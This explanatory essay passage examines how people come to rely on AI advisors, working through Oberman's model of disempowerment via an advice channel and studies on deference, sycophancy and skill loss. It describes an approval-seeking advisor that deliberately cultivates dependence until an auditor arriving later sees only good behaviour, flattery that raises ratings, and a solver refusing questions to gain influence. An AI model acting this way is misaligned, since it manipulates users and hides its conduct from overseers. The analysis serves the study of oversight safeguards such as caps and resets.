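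Even if such laws worked, they would not show that people can safely use a superintelligent solver. Aguirre includes general, passive oracles among the useful tools, but he says tools are probably manageable at least as long as they remain comparable to the best systems of March 2025, when he was writing. The leading systems of late 2026 are already far more capable.

A law can require a person to sign every step, but requiring good judgement is harder. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that probability. An authority that wanted to offer a guarantee for its gate could start by publishing the share of planted flaws that its gatekeepers catch.

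## How reliance on advice grows

Gatekeepers who catch most planted flaws in a programme's first year may catch fewer in its fifth. If the solver's plans keep working, checking them starts to feel like wasted effort. Oberman (2026) modelled this drift mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* and asked what limits how much power people lose to an advisor that can only talk.

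Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later the driver can no longer work out the route alone. The driver still wants to get to the same places and was free to ignore the assistant at any time.

### Two equations

The model divides time into rounds, and the advisor sends one message in each. It uses these quantities:

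- xₜ is the state of the world in round t, such as the condition of the city's pipes.
- mₜ is the advisor's message.
- εₜ is reliance, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice.
- T₀ gives the chances of each next state if the person acts as they would have without the advisor.
- D gives those chances if the person does what the message directs.

The next state comes from a mixture of the two:

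xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(xₜ) + εₜ D(xₜ, mₜ)

If ε is 0.2, the person follows the advice in about one round in five and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance itself changes according to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ) (1 − εₜ)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades with disuse. The factor 1 − εₜ is the room left for growth. With η = 0.01 and no fading, one message raises reliance from 0.2 to 0.208, but from 0.9 to only 0.901. If every message builds reliance at the same rate, it approaches η/(η + δ), which is close to 1 when fading is slow.

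In this model, a message can increase a person's reliance on advice even when it recommends exactly what they were already going to do. A reviewer who looks only for bad recommendations would find nothing wrong with it.

### Power as what a person can guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the results they can secure whatever the advisor says. For a utility function that scores each outcome, the guaranteed value is

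W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ)

Here π is the person's policy, σ is the advisor's policy for choosing messages, and V is the total utility that results. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The person chooses the policy that does best against the worst possible messages, with reliance held at its current level. Oberman calculates this guarantee for every possible utility, which avoids guessing what people want.

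Suppose a person can do either a hard task worth 1 or an easy task worth 0 in each round. Without advice, they would always do the hard one. If the advisor always recommends the easy one, they do the hard one only when they ignore the advice, so they can guarantee an average of 1 − ε per round.

Oberman proves that more reliance never improves any of these guarantees, as long as the advice can recommend anything the person could do alone. An advisor with more influence can always imitate one with less by using its extra influence to recommend what the person had already chosen. The worst case therefore stays the same or gets worse.

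This remains true even if the advisor is kind. An advisor that always recommends the hard task does no harm, but the guarantee is still 1 − ε because the person could not fully resist if the advice changed. By this strict standard, a patient who does whatever an excellent doctor recommends has lost power. Oberman's overall measure of loss therefore credits the advisor for advice that helps. But the guarantee is the relevant figure for a water authority that cannot verify its solver's motives.

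### When cultivating reliance pays

Now suppose the advisor tries to maximise the approval it receives over all rounds. It can answer, which means giving the most helpful reply without affecting reliance, or it can cultivate, which means giving a slightly less helpful reply that makes the person more dependent. The approval for each is

answer: q + αε

cultivate: q − c + αε

where q is the approval for the best answer and c is the approval lost by cultivating. The term αε reflects an assumption that people who rely on the advisor question the same answer less and rate it higher. Cultivating is then an investment:

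1. It costs c now.
2. It raises reliance in the next round by η(1 − ε), which brings αη(1 − ε) in extra approval.
3. In every round after that, the gain shrinks by a factor of γ for discounting and 1 − δ for fading.
4. The gains add up to γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)), and cultivating pays if this exceeds c.

For a person who starts with no reliance, solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

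Oberman's example has α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading, so the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An advisor with a lower discount factor always answers. With γ = 0.95, the advisor cares enough about later rounds to start cultivating. Each message then has less room to work in than the last, and cultivating stops paying when reliance reaches

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ) ≈ 0.47

Reliance takes 64 messages to rise from zero to this level, after which the advisor gives only the most helpful answers. An auditor who arrived in round 65 would see only good behaviour, although the person's guarantee would already have fallen by 47 per cent. A more patient advisor, with γ = 0.99, would raise reliance further and stop at about 0.90.

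An advisor gains less from cultivating reliance if that reliance fades. If it faded by 5 per cent per round, the patience threshold would rise to about 0.952, and the advisor with γ = 0.95 would never cultivate it.

Short sessions have a similar effect. Suppose reliance returns to zero after every τ rounds. A cultivating message in the first round then has only τ − 1 rounds in which to pay for itself, so it is worthwhile if

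αη(γ + γ² + … + γ^(τ−1)) > c

The left side is about 0.097 for a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 for one of 16, while the cost is 0.1. The exact break-even point is

τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ ≈ 15.6

The best policy therefore never cultivates in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones. Nobody could measure a real system's patience precisely enough to choose between those two lengths. However, a message that earns 0.01 per round needs at least ten further rounds to recover 0.1, so with these values for approval and growth, 11-round sessions would remove the incentive to cultivate, however patient the advisor was.

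### A check at launch, a cap and a reset

Suppose inspectors certify at launch that people barely rely on the advisor, and that no message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. The limit on messages excludes nothing, because the first equation already implies it. The certified level of reliance is accurate at launch, but reliance grows afterwards. In the example, it could be zero at launch and 0.47 after 64 rounds, with every message passing the check. Oberman proves that no limit based only on the starting level, without regard to the advisor's patience, can rule out an almost total loss.

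A cap is a mechanism outside the conversation that keeps reliance below some level ε̄ whatever the advisor says. The person's guaranteed total value is then lower than what they could achieve alone by at most

ε̄ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.95 and a gain of at most 1 per round, the largest possible total is 20. A cap of 0.01 limits the loss to 4, but a cap of 0.05 limits it only to 20, which gives no protection because that is the whole total. The formula has to cover the worst possible world. In the example with the hard and easy tasks, a cap of 0.05 limits the loss to 1. Under a cap, the advisor still has a reason to build reliance up to the permitted level, unless the cap is too low to leave room for it.

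The periodic reset in Oberman's model returns reliance to its starting level, so people who start at 0.6 go back to 0.6. If sessions are short enough, the reset removes the advisor's incentive to cultivate reliance for approval, but it does not limit reliance within a session. An advisor with some other motive could also build reliance much faster. With η = 0.2, reliance could rise from zero to 96 per cent by the last round of a 15-round session.

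None of these safeguards reverses changes already made to the world. If an advisor recommends demolishing a reservoir in every round, and people's reliance stays at a cap of 0.05, the chance that the reservoir is still standing after t rounds is 0.95ᵗ, which is about 5 per cent after 60 rounds. Resetting reliance to zero would not rebuild the reservoir. Regular resets would not prevent the demolition either if reliance grew again in every session, because the small chance of demolition in each session would eventually add up.

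### How much people already defer

Unlike the person at the start of Oberman's example, most people do not ignore chatbots. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those people said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of people who had only chatted about hobbies. More than 60 per cent followed advice even when the stakes were high. Following it brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with the chats about hobbies.

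The share of people who follow some advice is not the same as ε, because somebody who takes up a suggestion to walk more has handed over very little of their behaviour. But the result makes it hard to defend a starting level of zero. If a person's reliance started at 0.75, the advisor in Oberman's example would never cultivate, because 0.75 is already above its stopping level. The person would still have lost three-quarters of the guarantee.

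### Whether reliance grows with use

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Their stated willingness to take its advice rose slightly with each session, by about 0.08 points on the rating scale. It rose even in the group whose chatbot kept no memory of earlier days.

That supports the idea that reliance grows with use, but it also suggests that resets may not reduce it. Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but the advisory solver already keeps no memory between questions, and erasing a machine's memory does not erase the operations manager's habits. To lower the manager's reliance, the authority would probably have to give its staff time away from the solver.

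Habits at work also suggest that reliance grows with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have switched from approving each action to watching for trouble, and a single number for reliance cannot represent that change. The increase may also partly reflect distrustful users giving up the tool long before their 750th session.

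Reliance may also rise quickly and then level off. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. The gap between people's inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a 7-point scale, with a flattering AI than with a neutral one. The effect appeared early and persisted. Oberman's second equation can produce this pattern if reliance both grows and fades quickly.

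The best evidence against steady growth in reliance comes from people who consider themselves experts. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions each. The AI's advice was always sound, but participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. When the AI advised on every decision, the rate at which self-rated experts let it correct their mistakes fell from 56.7 to 41.4 per cent. The groups were small, and this decline could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

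When the AI sometimes declined to advise, the experts' acceptance rate instead rose slightly, from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent. The gap between the two groups of experts at the end was clearer (p = 0.01). The experts whose AI sometimes declined also found the work less mentally tiring. Among the other participants, acceptance tended to be lower when the AI sometimes declined.

The authority's gatekeepers are experts too, so they may tire of a solver that comments on everything, and an occasional refusal could make them more receptive to its other answers. In Oberman's terms, a refusal could have a positive η, so a solver whose goal was more influence might refuse a few questions.

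### Flattery and approval

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than replies that challenged them. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

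This supports the idea that some replies build reliance, but contradicts the assumption that they reduce approval. If flattery immediately earns more approval, c is negative. The patience threshold then disappears, and short sessions can't remove the incentive, because flattery is rewarded in the first round. For systems trained on ratings, the problem may be worse than the one Oberman modelled.

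Developers can reduce flattery, however. Stanford (2026) reported that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Only 0.076 per cent had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. But about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave positive ratings more often than average to those with at least moderate potential for such distortion.

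Training does not necessarily reproduce the pattern in those ratings exactly. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. When it chose the best of up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering ones barely changed. Neither this study nor the experiments on flattery measured α, the extra approval that a reliant person gives to the same answer. The incentive to cultivate reliance that Oberman describes depends on α, which remains an assumption.

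### Fading skills, changing wants and readers who think

Oberman keeps T₀ fixed, which assumes that people never lose the ability to act alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematics and reading comprehension. Participants did better while they had AI help, but afterwards they did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up.

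In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it was made easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more. But more independent effort was associated with larger gains in estimated ability, which fits the idea that skills develop less when AI does the reasoning.

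Skill loss would increase the loss in Oberman's model. Suppose disuse reduces the value per round of a person's own work from 1 to 0.8. With reliance at 0.47, the guarantee is about 0.53 × 0.8 = 0.42 instead of 0.53. Resetting reliance to zero would raise it only to 0.8. The authority could lose its ability to judge plans through disuse even if its solver had never tried to make anyone dependent.

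The model also leaves out changes in what people want. After years of plans that favour cheap treatment, officials might stop caring about replacing pipes. They would then approve such plans freely, and a measure based on their new wishes would show no loss.

The model also omits learning from messages, which makes it too pessimistic. The person in it can only obey a message or ignore it. A real driver told to turn left might guess that there is a traffic jam ahead and choose a third route. An engineer who sees that the solver recommends phosphate in the north first might realise that the pipes there are in poor condition and design a different remedy. Oberman shows that people who can learn from messages never have a worse guarantee than people who can't. Both have the same guarantee when reliance is complete, because people then never carry out their own plans.

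### A solver that nobody trains on approval

If reliance brings the solver no reward, α is zero. Cultivating reliance then reduces approval without adding any reward, so the best policy never does it. Consequence-invariant training would remove the incentive, provided the training works and the solver has no other goal that reliance would serve.

Consequence-invariant training forbids choosing between two released versions by their customer ratings after a year. If a vendor did this, the incentive to cultivate reliance could return. Reliance would have had time to affect the ratings, so the vendor would be selecting for versions that cultivate it, even without ever training on approval.

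Reliance can also grow without any incentive. Oberman sets η to zero for a helpful answer, yet in the driving example accurate directions led the driver to stop checking. If every good plan raised reliance by 1 per cent of the remaining room, with no fading, 60 monthly consultations would bring it from zero to about 45 per cent, nearly the level the cultivating advisor aimed for.

Relying on a good solver may be sensible, and the authority could gain a great deal from it. But people may carry their trust over to a different system. If the authority buys a new version in the sixth year, its gatekeepers may read that version's first plan as casually as they read the old version's last one.

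The authority could cap reliance by having its engineers plan some of the work without the solver. If they did this for one district in ten, reliance could still reach about 90 per cent, and Oberman's bound would guarantee almost nothing. The engineers would at least keep practising, and the authority would have unassisted plans to compare with the solver's. Oberman warns that the people who enforce a cap also use the solver. Officials who have come to trust it may see the unassisted planning as an expensive exercise and cancel it.
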